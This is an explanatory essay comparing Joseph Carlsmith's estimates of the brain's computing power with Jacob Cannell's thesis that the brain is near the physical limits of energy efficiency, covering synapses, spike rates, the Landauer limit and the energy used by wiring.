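# Cannell's brain efficiency thesis and Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computing power

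## What Carlsmith and Cannell each set out to measure

The human brain turns sensory input into behaviour using roughly 20 watts of power. For decades people have tried to estimate how powerful a computer would have to be to do the same work. The mathematician John von Neumann made a rough attempt in a book published in 1958, the year after his death, and the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later used such estimates to predict when machines would catch up with people. The usual unit is FLOP/s, the number of floating point operations a computer does per second. A floating point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers. The estimates are so large that writers give them in powers of ten, where 1e15 is a 1 followed by fifteen zeros and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

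In September 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, whose academic background was in philosophy, published a long study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), he consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the figure. He concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed. He asked readers to treat these numbers as tentative, because neuroscientists have reached no consensus and the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter account he posted the same week, compares the central figure with the hardware of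 the day. A V100 graphics chip cost about $10,000 and performed up to 1e14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer cost about $1 billion and performed around 4e17.

Jacob Cannell published *Brain Efficiency* in 2022 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. Cannell (2022) argued that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine can be with 10 watts of power, a surface like the brain's for losing heat, and about ten billion moments of experience to learn from. A conventional machine here is one that erases bits and loses its signal energy as heat, as all chips in wide use do. Cannell called Carlsmith's central figure reasonable in a footnote, but objected that poorly informed estimates had made the range around it too wide and that Carlsmith had ignored the energy that wiring uses. An admirer of the essay who could not judge its physics, and who wondered why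 so few people had discussed the essay, later offered money for a review in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*.

### Why each of them wrote

Moravec and Kurzweil had projected the growth of computer hardware to find when it would equal the brain. The obvious objection is that hardware does nothing without software. In machine learning, developers get the software by training, which means running a system many times while adjusting it, and this takes far more computation than using the system once. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. The two amounts are related, though, so an estimate of the computation needed to run a brain-like system can help estimate the computation needed to train one.

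His colleague Ajeya Cotra was building a forecast of that kind. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it might take to train "transformative AI". She posted the whole project for comment on 18 September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*, a week after Carlsmith's full report came out. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* describes the brain figure as the first step of her method, a step Carlsmith had just completed. Carlsmith says this use was his main reason for counting FLOP/s, even though memory and the speed of moving data matter just as much to a working computer.

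Cannell wanted to know how much room for improvement would remain once AI matched the brain. If the brain falls six orders of magnitude short of the practical limits of energy efficiency, hardware could improve about a millionfold after that point. This would take perhaps two decades at recent rates, but might take far less if AI sped up its own development. If the brain is already near the limits, hardware has little room to improve, and takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it) should be slower. In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had put the gap at about six orders of magnitude. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a later critique of Cannell's energy argument, quotes Cannell as saying that Yudkowsky was "completely out of his depth".

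### Spikes, synapses and the cost of erasing a bit

The brain contains about 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A neuron receives signals mainly on its dendrites, which branch off from the cell body. When the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along a long fibre, the axon, to the synapses, which are its junctions with other neurons. A spike that arrives at a synapse can release chemicals that raise or lower the voltage in the receiving neuron, making it more or less likely to fire. Modellers often represent the expected size of this effect with a single number, the synaptic weight. The brain learns partly by changing these weights in response to experience.

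Carlsmith and Cannell both base their main count of operations on spikes arriving at synapses. Cannell also closely examines axons and dendrites as interconnect, the wiring that carries signals between parts of a chip or brain, because sending a signal along a wire uses energy regardless of what the receiving end does with it.

Nobody knows how much of the remaining biology a model would have to include. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote his report, no one had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of settings.

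Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the heat released by erasing a bit, which means putting a two-state device into one particular state regardless of its previous state. Ordinary arithmetic erases information too. A computer that adds 58 and 23 and keeps only the answer, 81, can no longer recover the two original numbers. Erasure lowers the computer's entropy, and since total entropy cannot fall, the surroundings must take up the difference as heat. The minimum heat per erased bit is the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature it is about 3e-21 joules. A computer could in principle avoid releasing this heat by never discarding information, for instance by storing one of the inputs of each addition along with the sum. Cannell adds that any useful conventional device must release well over the minimum, because a switch operating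 right at the limit would either be wrong half the time or take forever.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Carlsmith tries to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a human brain can do. He treats a task as a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a hard software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it, or taking no more than a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature*. He does not consider whether the computer would be conscious. He assumes that it has adequate memory and bandwidth and that the right program has already been found, so a computer rated at 1e15 FLOP/s might fail to match a person even if his estimate is correct.

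Carlsmith uses a bridge analogy to explain why his estimates don't give the minimum computation needed to match the brain. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across a river that already has one bridge, and you wonder whether you have enough bricks. If the old bridge is brick, you can count its bricks, and if it is steel, you can try to work out how many bricks would replace the steel. If the answer is 100,000, you know that the minimum is no higher, but you don't know how much lower it is, because you have studied one example and have not derived the limits of economical bridge-building. The brain is like the old bridge, and a better design might do the same tasks with much less computation. Both of Carlsmith's headline probabilities concern how much computation is likely to be enough, and neither sets a lower bound on the requirement.

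Paul Christiano, then a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith that he expected there to be at least some tasks for which the brain's methods are close to the best possible and also use most of its resources. If so, an estimate of the computation the brain uses for those tasks would be close to the minimum they require. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

People also speak of the FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain, but Carlsmith doubts that this is a definite quantity. Asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge makes little sense until one says what the comparison is for. The same difficulty arises even with machines that engineers understand completely. A simulation of the MOS 6502, an old microprocessor, that plays the video game *Donkey Kong* "the way the 6502 does it" might copy every transistor, only the logic gates, or only the overall layout, and each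 choice requires a different amount of computation. Carlsmith suggests that any definition, when applied to a V100 chip, should give the 1e14 FLOP/s that the chip actually performs. A definition based on simulating every transistor fails this test because the simulation would need far more than that. For the brain, he reports 2008 estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that run from 1e15 FLOP/s for a coarse model to 1e43 for one that follows the behaviour of single molecules.

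Carlsmith does give a median for one narrower quantity, the fewest FLOP/s needed to run a model with a unit for each neuron and a connection for each synapse, each playing roughly the same role as its counterpart in the brain. That median is also about 1e15, though he admits that the choice of model is somewhat arbitrary. Cannell probably had this figure in mind when he endorsed the median of Carlsmith's distribution. But he describes it as a distribution over the brain's computing power, which is close to the notion that Carlsmith found underspecified.

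Cannell sets out to measure the fourth quantity, efficiency, which is the number of useful operations the brain gets from a joule compared with the most that physics allows. Efficiency can vary independently of the other three quantities. A computer that matched the brain with 1e15 FLOP/s would satisfy Carlsmith's definition whether it drew 20 watts or 200 kilowatts, though it would be 10,000 times less efficient at 200 kilowatts. A brain could also perform every operation at the lowest possible energy and still perform far more operations than its tasks require.

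One reader raised much the same worry, objecting that Cannell had credited the brain with as much computation as existing hardware would need to emulate it, which left open the possibility that brains and artificial networks are both wasteful by orders of magnitude. Cannell replied in the comments on *Brain Efficiency* that he had never used emulation as his standard and that his subject was "how close the brain is to known physical computational limits". An answer in operations per joule still requires a count of operations, and Carlsmith points out that such a count is meaningless without a justification for what is counted. Ion channels in the brain, for example, open and close many more times per second than spikes reach synapses. Cannell counts each synaptic event as one to ten low-precision multiplications and additions. This is a sensible choice because most of the computation in artificial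 neural networks consists of the same operations, but a different choice would change the efficiency figure.

### Cannell's measures of efficiency

Cannell breaks efficiency down into several measures:

- energy, in operations per joule
- space, in operations per square or cubic millimetre
- speed, as the delay in performing important learned tasks
- circuits, as the size and number of steps that basic tasks such as vision require
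- data, as the number of observations it takes to learn to a given standard

Cannell sets aside the efficiency of the mind's "software", the methods of thought that people pick up from their culture, because these are still changing quickly. He also limits his claim about circuits to tasks that mattered in evolution, and grants that the brain is probably poor at multiplying large numbers.

Cannell estimates that the brain is one or two orders of magnitude larger than it needs to be, and attributes the excess to cooling. A brain a tenth as wide that gave off the same heat would reach about 1,180 kelvin if it could lose heat only by radiation. Commenters replied that neither brains nor chips cool mainly by radiation. A fluid can carry heat from a small device to a large radiator, and one commenter calculated that a fast flow of water through pipes with a cross-section of 0.01 square metres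 could remove 400 megawatts. Cooling may well help to explain the size of an animal's brain, but it restricts engineers much less.

Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while chips run at around a billion cycles a second. Cannell argues that the brain is slow because this saves energy. For a device already near its energy limit, power use rises in proportion to how often it switches, so a machine with the brain's design running a thousand times faster would draw about 10 kilowatts instead of 10 watts. Running slowly lets the brain keep a very large memory in use on little power.

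The evidence for circuits is less direct. People can recognise what they see in between a tenth of a second and a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps from one brain area to the next. Cannell infers from this that the brain's learned circuits use nearly the fewest steps possible. He adds that artificial networks trained on images develop features like those in the visual cortex, which suggests that both converged on a good solution. A commenter objected that evolution could never have found an algorithm that needs less total work but a thousand sequential steps, because neurons are too slow to run it. Cannell replied in the comments that sequential methods have a large overhead from fetching data from distant memory, and he revised the essay's section on circuits to make this point. The commenter was not persuaded, and rightly so, because an algorithm can take few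 steps and still do a great deal of work in each one.

The data comparisons use systems from before 2022. Cannell estimates that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, matched human champions at Go after about 40,000 games. He thinks a professional plays roughly that many in a career, though the program examined many more imagined positions per move. GPT-3, an early large language model, trained on about 100 billion words, while a person encounters perhaps 10 billion in a long life. He concludes that machines had arguably caught up with the brain's data efficiency in vision, and in Go when measured by games played, but that the brain still led in language.

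Energy is the measure that relates directly to Carlsmith's report, and the arguments about speed and space also depend on it. The power a computer draws equals its operations per second multiplied by the energy each operation uses. Carlsmith uses the brain's power and the Landauer limit to calculate the maximum number of operations per second the brain could perform. Cannell uses the power and an estimate of the operations per second to calculate how far the energy per operation is above the physical minimum. He also calculates a maximum as Carlsmith does, to rule out counts much higher than his own.

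## How each gets from synapses to operations per second

Carlsmith and Cannell both start by multiplying the number of synapses in the brain by the number of spikes that reach a synapse each second and the number of arithmetic operations needed to capture the effect of one spike. Carlsmith gets 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s this way, and Cannell gets 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s.

### Carlsmith's mechanistic method

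Carlsmith's main approach, which he calls the mechanistic method, is to estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to model the brain's signalling closely enough to do the brain's tasks. He assumes that events inside a cell affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out most of the cell's chemistry. He makes separate estimates for ordinary signalling between neurons, for learning, and for the brain's less familiar kinds of signal.

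Most of the sources Carlsmith consulted put the average at 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 1e14 to 1e15 in the whole brain. For the spike rate he uses 0.1 to 1 per second. Earlier writers often assumed far higher rates, in some cases 100 per second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but spikes use too much energy for the average to be so high. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated how many spikes the energy supply of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, could support, and arrived at an average of 0.16 per second for each neuron. When he chose every parameter to understate the energy a spike uses, the average rose only to 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body does.

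Carlsmith gives these metabolic figures more weight than direct recordings, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active neurons. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings may miss them. Some of the experts he spoke to still use an average of 10 spikes per second. If they are right, the top of his range rises tenfold.

Together the two figures give 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arriving at synapses every second. In the simplest model, each spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by the synaptic weight, so a computer needs one addition per spike. Artificial neural networks multiply each input by a weight before adding, but a spike either happens or doesn't, so no multiplication is needed. Carlsmith also guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, where a standard FLOP uses 32 bits. Most of the estimates he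 cites put the information in a synapse's strength at about five bits or fewer.

One FLOP per spike therefore gives 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s. For his upper figure, Carlsmith allows 100 FLOPs per spike, which raises the top of the range to 1e17. Forty of these, a figure from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, cover the time course of the spike's effect. The channels that open in the receiving cell take a while to close, so the effect fades over some milliseconds and can combine with the effects of other spikes. The other 60 are a margin for whatever the simple model leaves out. For example, synapses often release nothing when a spike arrives, and the brain might use this randomness in some complicated way.

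All of this assumes that an idle synapse requires no computation. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, that means 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second, before counting the operations in each update. Carlsmith thinks the idle updates reflect how people program simulations and have little to do with what the brain achieves, but he still lists leaving them out among the main reasons his range could be too low.

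### Firing, learning and other signals

A model must also work out when each neuron fires, and the computation this takes may not be negligible. Synapses outnumber neurons by a thousand to one or more, but a simulation may have to check every neuron a thousand times a second, while a synapse receives at most one spike a second on Carlsmith's figures. The simulation may therefore have to make roughly as many neuron checks as there are spikes arriving at synapses.

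Carlsmith takes his range for firing from three existing models, each multiplied by 1e11 neurons. The first is an artificial neuron common in machine learning, which adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. Running it once per neuron every 10 milliseconds takes about 1e13 FLOP/s. The second, by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, can reproduce many of the firing patterns of real neurons. It takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond for each neuron, or about 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain. The third is the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents that cross a neuron's membrane. It takes 120 FLOPs per tenth of a millisecond for each neuron, or about 1e17 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith uses this as his upper figure because he believes even this model is more detailed than the brain's tasks require.

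The compute needed for learning is harder to estimate, because neuroscientists have no agreed model of how the brain learns. A rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it might take three to five FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the method that trains most artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run the network. Some theorists give each synapse several internal variables that change at different speeds, so that new learning does not wipe out old memories, and this might multiply the compute by 2 to 30. Carlsmith settles on 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike, the same as for transmission. He expects many of the brain's changes to take little compute to model because they are slow. For instance, adult mice lose and regrow only 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small outgrowths that receive many of a neuron's synapses, over two weeks.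 The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told him that the brain may tune its ion channels as well as its synapses, which could raise the estimate because the brain has considerably more channels.

Carlsmith expects the remaining kinds of signal to add little to the total. Neurons release small proteins called neuropeptides that spread to whole groups of cells, but a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet. Glia, the brain's other cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but one estimate is that each non-neuronal cell uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron. Electrical synapses, which let current pass directly between cells, could add more. The current flows continuously, so a simulation might have to update them every millisecond. They would then account for most of the computation unless they were about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses. He leaves them out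 mainly because neuroscientists treat them as minor, but he concedes that the field's priorities may partly reflect old assumptions and the limits of its instruments.

Transmission, firing and learning each come to roughly 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Their sum would be about 3e13 to 3e17, but Carlsmith keeps the original range because the inputs are too rough to justify the correction.

Counting synapses could also overestimate the brain's computing power, much as counting transistors overestimates a V100 chip's. Allowing one FLOP per clock cycle for each of the chip's 2e10 transistors gives 2e19 FLOP/s, but the chip performs 1e14. Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. If so, a model could follow groups of neurons instead of individual cells. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing than those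 for higher ones, and says that with more time he would have looked into this possibility first.

### Two checks from vision

Carlsmith's functional method starts from software that already does the work of some part of the brain and scales up the computation it uses to the whole brain. Hans Moravec had tried this with the retina, the layer of neural tissue in the eye that first processes what we see. The retina sends its output along about a million nerve fibres. Moravec allowed 100 calculations per fibre to detect an edge or a movement, ten times a second, which makes 1e9 calculations per second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy use or synapses, which gives 1e12 to 1e15 calculations per second for the brain.

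Moravec's figure leaves out much of what the retina does, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Newer neural networks that predict the retina's spikes would need 1e13 or 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, and 1e16 to 1e20 when scaled up to the brain. Some of the gap must arise because reproducing a train of spikes takes more computation than finding edges. The networks may also be larger than they need to be. Carlsmith points out that image classifiers handle much bigger pictures with about the same amount of computation.

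His other check uses one of those classifiers, EfficientNet-B2, which takes about 1e9 FLOP to label a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their pace takes 1e10 FLOP/s. To scale this up to the brain, Carlsmith has to guess what share of the visual cortex does comparable work, and how much larger the classifier would have to be to classify unfamiliar images as well as people do. He tries shares from 10% of the visual cortex down to 1% of V1, the area that handles early visual processing, and size increases of 10 to 1,000 times. The results run from 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

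Carlsmith admits that he more or less invented the factor of 1,000. He also worries that the share may have no real meaning, like asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. He concludes only that the mechanistic range is probably not much too low. Even that conclusion is generous, because two guesses this loose were likely to give results that overlapped with 1e13 to 1e17 whatever the truth was.

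Overall, Carlsmith judges that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform the brain's tasks. This figure is the middle of the mechanistic range on a logarithmic scale. He sees a less than 10% chance that the tasks require more than 1e21 FLOP/s, which is four orders of magnitude above the top of that range. He thinks this unlikely partly because he derives a cap of about 7e21 FLOP/s from the brain's energy supply.

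### Cannell's count

In a single paragraph of *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell multiplies about 2e14 synapses by a rate of about 0.5 spikes per second to get 1e14 synaptic events per second. He treats each event as equivalent to one analog multiplication or to fewer than ten simpler operations. He therefore estimates that the brain performs about 1e14 to 1e15 multiplications and additions per second, at low to medium precision.

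Cannell counts multiplications where Carlsmith counts additions because he thinks spikes carry more than binary information. A single spike is binary, but the timing of several can represent a graded value, and synapses adapt over short periods in ways that could decode it. Carlsmith considers a version of this idea, in which the synapse multiplies a firing rate by its weight, but replies that conveying a rate takes several spikes, so the synapse should need fewer than two FLOPs per spike. The difference is too small to affect an estimate in powers of ten. The two also assume similar precision, with Cannell assuming about 8 bits for the more precise synapses.

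They differ more in how they treat the neuron itself. Carlsmith budgets as much computation for deciding when neurons fire as he does for synapses, whereas Cannell has no separate budget for firing decisions. In a comment on *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell describes synapses as the main elements for both computing and memory, and says neurons convert the results into spikes and send them over longer distances. On this view, almost all the useful work happens at synapses, so counting synaptic events is enough. Within his range, Cannell leans towards 1e15, arguing that the brain's wiring already uses about as much energy as that much computing would.

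### Is Carlsmith's range too wide?

Cannell complained that poorly informed estimates had made Carlsmith's range too wide. Comparing the inputs each of them used shows why the range is so wide.

| | Carlsmith | Cannell |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 to 1e15 | about 2e14 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 to 1 | about 0.5 |
| Operations per spike | 1 to 100 | 1 to 10 |
| Operations per second | 1e13 to 1e17 | 1e14 to 1e15 |

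Carlsmith's range spans four orders of magnitude. The number of synapses accounts for one of them, the spike rate for another, and the operations per spike for the remaining two. Cannell instead uses single values for the number of synapses and the spike rate. Their product, 1e14 events per second, is exactly in the middle of Carlsmith's range for the same quantity. Cannell's figure of 2e14 synapses is reasonable, since AI Impacts, a research group that Carlsmith draws on for spike rates, puts the number between 1.8e14 and 3.2e14. Carlsmith could probably have narrowed his range for synapses by sifting the evidence more strictly, and the complaint is fair to that extent.

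It is less fair as an account of how Carlsmith reached his figures. He reviews estimates far above his own range, including two of about 1e21 that treat proteins or microtubules (fine tubes inside cells) as tiny processors, but he does not average them into his answer. He also rejects the assumption of 100 spikes per second that inflated many older estimates. When he relies on weak evidence, such as the image classifiers, he says so and gives the result little weight.

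The number of operations per spike is a different kind of unknown, because even exact counts of synapses and spikes would not tell us whether the brain's tasks depend on the time course of a spike's effect, the chemistry of learning, or what happens in the dendrites. Carlsmith found that experts' answers often depended on their starting point. Some start with a simple model that has worked in places and ask for a reason to complicate it, while others start with the cell in all its detail and ask for proof that a given simplification loses nothing. Cannell sides with those who prefer simple models by allowing fewer than ten operations per spike. He may well be right, but he has not shown that the people who disagree with him are badly informed.

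### A neuron that takes a deep network to predict

In Carlsmith's survey, the best evidence for a much higher figure concerns dendrites. They can produce spikes of their own, and inputs that arrive close together can have a combined effect quite different from their sum. Simple models instead treat dendrites as wires that carry inputs to the cell body.

In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues fed random synaptic inputs to a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. To do this accurately they needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, which predicted the timing of spikes well and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose conductance depends on voltage. When the researchers removed the effects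 of these receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

The seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications, each with an addition, per millisecond of simulated time. Carlsmith calculates that this is 2e10 FLOP/s for one cell and 2e21 for 1e11 cells, which is above the level he thinks has less than a 10% chance of being required. Dividing Cannell's total by the same number of neurons gives 1,000 to 10,000 operations per second for each. If the brain's tasks depended on everything the seven-layer network captures, Cannell's count would be too low by a factor of at least two million.

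There are good reasons to doubt the estimate based on Beniaguev and colleagues' network. They describe the network's size as an upper bound and expect that someone could find a smaller one. They aimed to predict individual spikes and voltages very precisely, and nobody knows whether the brain's tasks depend on such precision. Their target was itself a simulation, so the result depends on how accurately that simulation represents a living cell. Multiplying by 1e11 also treats every neuron as a large cortical cell, but about 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small cells with few synapses. Leaving out the cerebellum would still leave a very large total of 4e20 operations per second, about a fifth of the original estimate.

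Earlier work had needed less computation. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues used a two-layer network to account for 94% of the variation in a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron, against 82% with one layer. Dario Amodei, then a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, gave Carlsmith a more general argument that dendrites add only modestly to the computation required. Dendrites branch like a tree, so each branch can combine only the inputs that reach it. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one FLOP, and each non-linear step takes ten. Treating the neuron as a single point takes 1,010 FLOPs. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own non-linear step, raises this only to 1,120. Since a tree cannot have more such steps than inputs, dendrites could increase the total by a factor of at most about 11.

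Carlsmith points out a gap in the argument. It compares dendrites with a model that already processes every input at every time step, whereas his own estimate counts operations only for spikes that arrive. If a simulation had to recompute 100 branches every millisecond, the compute required could rise a hundredfold. The tree argument makes compute requirements on the scale of Beniaguev's network less plausible, but it does not show that the lower half of Carlsmith's range, or Cannell's figure, is high enough.

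A network that predicts a neuron's behavior may also use more computation than the neuron usefully performs. Carlsmith remarks that predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but this doesn't mean a hurricane can do a supercomputer's work. Cannell similarly said in the comments on *Brain Efficiency* that closely emulating a brain could take arbitrarily more computation than the brain itself performs. This defends his count better than it defends an estimate of the computation needed to run a brain-like model, because someone who can only copy the neuron has to run the whole copy, including any computation that isn't useful.

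To distinguish between the two, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed training a living layer 5 neuron to do a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as classifying handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence that simple models of the neuron leave out useful computation. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could do it.

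## What the brain's energy budget shows

Carlsmith and Cannell both compare the brain's energy supply with the Landauer limit. Carlsmith applies the limit almost unchanged. Cannell adds the energy he considers unavoidable for making a switch reliable, sending a signal along a wire and multiplying with noisy parts. These additions raise his minimum energy for one multiplication to about 300,000 times the limit for one bit. Most of the later argument was about whether the extra energy is unavoidable.

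### Carlsmith's ceiling

Most estimates of the brain's power consumption fall between 10 and 20 watts. Carlsmith uses 20 for his limit method because he wants an upper bound. He sets the temperature at 310 kelvin because the brain must shed its heat through the blood and skull, however cold the outside air is. At that temperature, erasing a bit releases at least 3e-21 joules, so the brain can erase at most 20 / 3e-21, or about 7e21, bits per second.

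If the brain does ordinary arithmetic, this can be converted to FLOP/s. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases at least 8 bits. That puts the ceiling at about 9e20 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. Real circuits also erase bits in intermediate steps. Among the digital multiplier designs that Hänninen and colleagues compared in 2011, the most efficient erased 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the ceiling to about 1e19.

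But Carlsmith denies that he has found a strict bound, because the brain may not do ordinary arithmetic. He extends his bridge analogy. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of the old bridge used no more than 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough for a new one, but if it is steel, you can infer very little from the amount of mortar. Similarly, you can't infer anything about FLOPs from a limit on erased bits unless the brain's operations erase bits roughly as FLOPs do. In principle they need not, because a reversible computer, which never discards information, erases almost nothing.

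Carlsmith therefore also has to assume that the smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce it. The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel both thought this likely. Riedel pointed out that perception consists largely of discarding information. For example, trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain has to reduce them to a decision about whether to dodge a flying rock to the left or the right. Paul Christiano was less sure that erasure is the natural way to compute. He said that if evolution had found useful reversible operations early on, brains might have relied on them.

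### How much heat the brain gives off

Carlsmith finds it more convincing to look at the energy the brain's parts actually use. The Landauer limit is 0.69 kT, where kT is a unit physicists often use for such energies. In 1998 Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated that synapses and cells use 1e5 to 1e8 kT for each bit they handle. A spike in the cortex uses 1e10 to 1e11 kT. Even one molecule of ATP, which powers most of the cell's work, releases about 25 kT. The brain consumes at most about 2e20 ATP molecules a second, and Christiano was very confident that it needs at least ten to do the work of one FLOP. If so, fewer than 2e19 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain.

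The brain also seems unlikely to compute in a nearly reversible way. It is warm, has large components, boosts its signals to overcome noise, and relies on diffusion, which always increases entropy. Some biological processes can be much more efficient. For example, the machinery that assembles proteins uses only about ten times the Landauer limit per step.

Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, was more cautious. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), he suggested that some slow processes, such as those involved in learning, might release less than kT per useful operation. He knew of no evidence either way and thought it reasonable to assume any effect would be small.

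Carlsmith concludes that the brain's tasks are very unlikely to require more than 7e21 FLOP/s. But he admits that his best evidence is about heat and hardly uses Landauer's principle. Once the argument depends on how much energy neurons waste, there is no special reason to set the limit at 0.69 kT per FLOP.

### Cannell's floors for switches, wires and synapses

Cannell measures energy in electronvolts (eV). One eV is about 1.6e-19 joules, and the Landauer limit is about 0.02 eV. A device holds a bit by keeping an energy barrier between two states, but random thermal motion can push the device over the barrier and flip the bit. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell gives an error rate of about 1% for a switch operating at 0.1 eV and about 1e-25 at 1 eV. Even at the lower rate, a graphics chip with 1e10 transistors switching 1e9 times a second would average about one error every 12 days. He therefore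 allows about 1 eV for a reliable switch and 0.1 eV for one whose errors the system can tolerate.

For wires, he imagines a row of tiles about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron with 1 eV of energy. Each tile passes the bit to the next and loses a switch's worth of energy, so a reliable signal costs about 1 eV, or 1e-19 joules in his rounding, per bit per nanometre. He puts the average traffic on the brain's wiring at 10 bits per second. His result then corresponds to about 1e18 nanometres of axons and dendrites, which is a million kilometres:

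10 bits/s × 1e18 nm × 1e-19 J per bit per nm = 1 watt

At 0.1 eV per nanometre, the wiring would need about 0.1 watts.

Synapses need more energy per operation because Cannell treats them as analog multipliers, in which the number of charged particles crossing a membrane represents the answer. Each particle behaves a little randomly, so precision requires large numbers of them. With N particles and an error rate α for each, the precision in bits is approximately

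log₂ N − ½ log₂(2πe N α(1 − α))

where the second term is the information lost to noise. Cannell takes α to be 0.06 at the brain's working voltage of about 70 millivolts. This makes 2πe α(1 − α) almost exactly 1, and the formula reduces to ½ log₂ N. Eight bits of precision then require 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, particles, which he rounds to 100,000. At roughly 0.1 eV each, the minimum for one multiplication is about 6,000 eV. For 1e14 to 1e15 multiplications a second, this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.

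Wiring and synapses together therefore need at least 0.2 to 2 watts, and Cannell puts the brain's power use at 10 watts. He points out that the number of ions that actually cross the membrane at a typical synapse is close to his figure of 100,000.

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from the same biology. In a 2023 comment on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, he asked how a brain could be within a factor of a thousand of the limit when each spike arriving at a synapse releases some 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and sends thousands of ions through a membrane, all of which the cell must pump back. Cannell answered that a synapse must store a weight, multiply by it and update it, and that precise analog work takes many particles. Yudkowsky replied that this did not explain why so much redundancy was necessary.

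Cannell's formula explains it if the synapse needs eight bits. But every extra bit quadruples the number of particles, so the answer depends heavily on that choice. Cannell cites measurements that put the average precision of synapses at about five bits, which in his formula gives 1,000 particles and a minimum energy of about 100 eV. He prefers eight because artificial networks seem to need five to eight bits to learn, and because the most precise synapses would account for most of the total energy. These are reasonable grounds for a guess, but both concern the precision of the stored weight. A single event can hardly be accurate to eight bits, because synapses so often fail to respond to a spike.

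### Did Carlsmith ignore the wiring?

Carlsmith's report cites a loose estimate that spikes use 17% of the energy in grey matter, where most of the synapses are, so Cannell's footnote is not literally right that it "ignores interconnect energy". The report also cites a loose estimate that 40% of the brain's energy goes on housekeeping, such as making proteins. Carlsmith leaves both in his budget because removing them would not change the answer by an order of magnitude. He is right, since subtracting both would only lower his ceiling from 7e21 to about 3e21.

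Carlsmith also discusses what he calls the communication method, which estimates how much a machine can compute from how much data it can move. Christiano estimated roughly that the brain sends 1e9 bytes a second over long distances and 1e11 between nearby neurons. A V100 chip moves 10 to 300 times as much. If the balance between moving data and computing is similar in the brain and the chip, the brain's equivalent would be at most the chip's 1e14 FLOP/s. AI Impacts used a different measure of communication, based on searching a large network, and got 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate and gave them little weight.

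Carlsmith never calculates the minimum energy that the wiring could use. Cannell's complaint is fair if limited to this omission, but it has little effect on an upper bound that is already so high.

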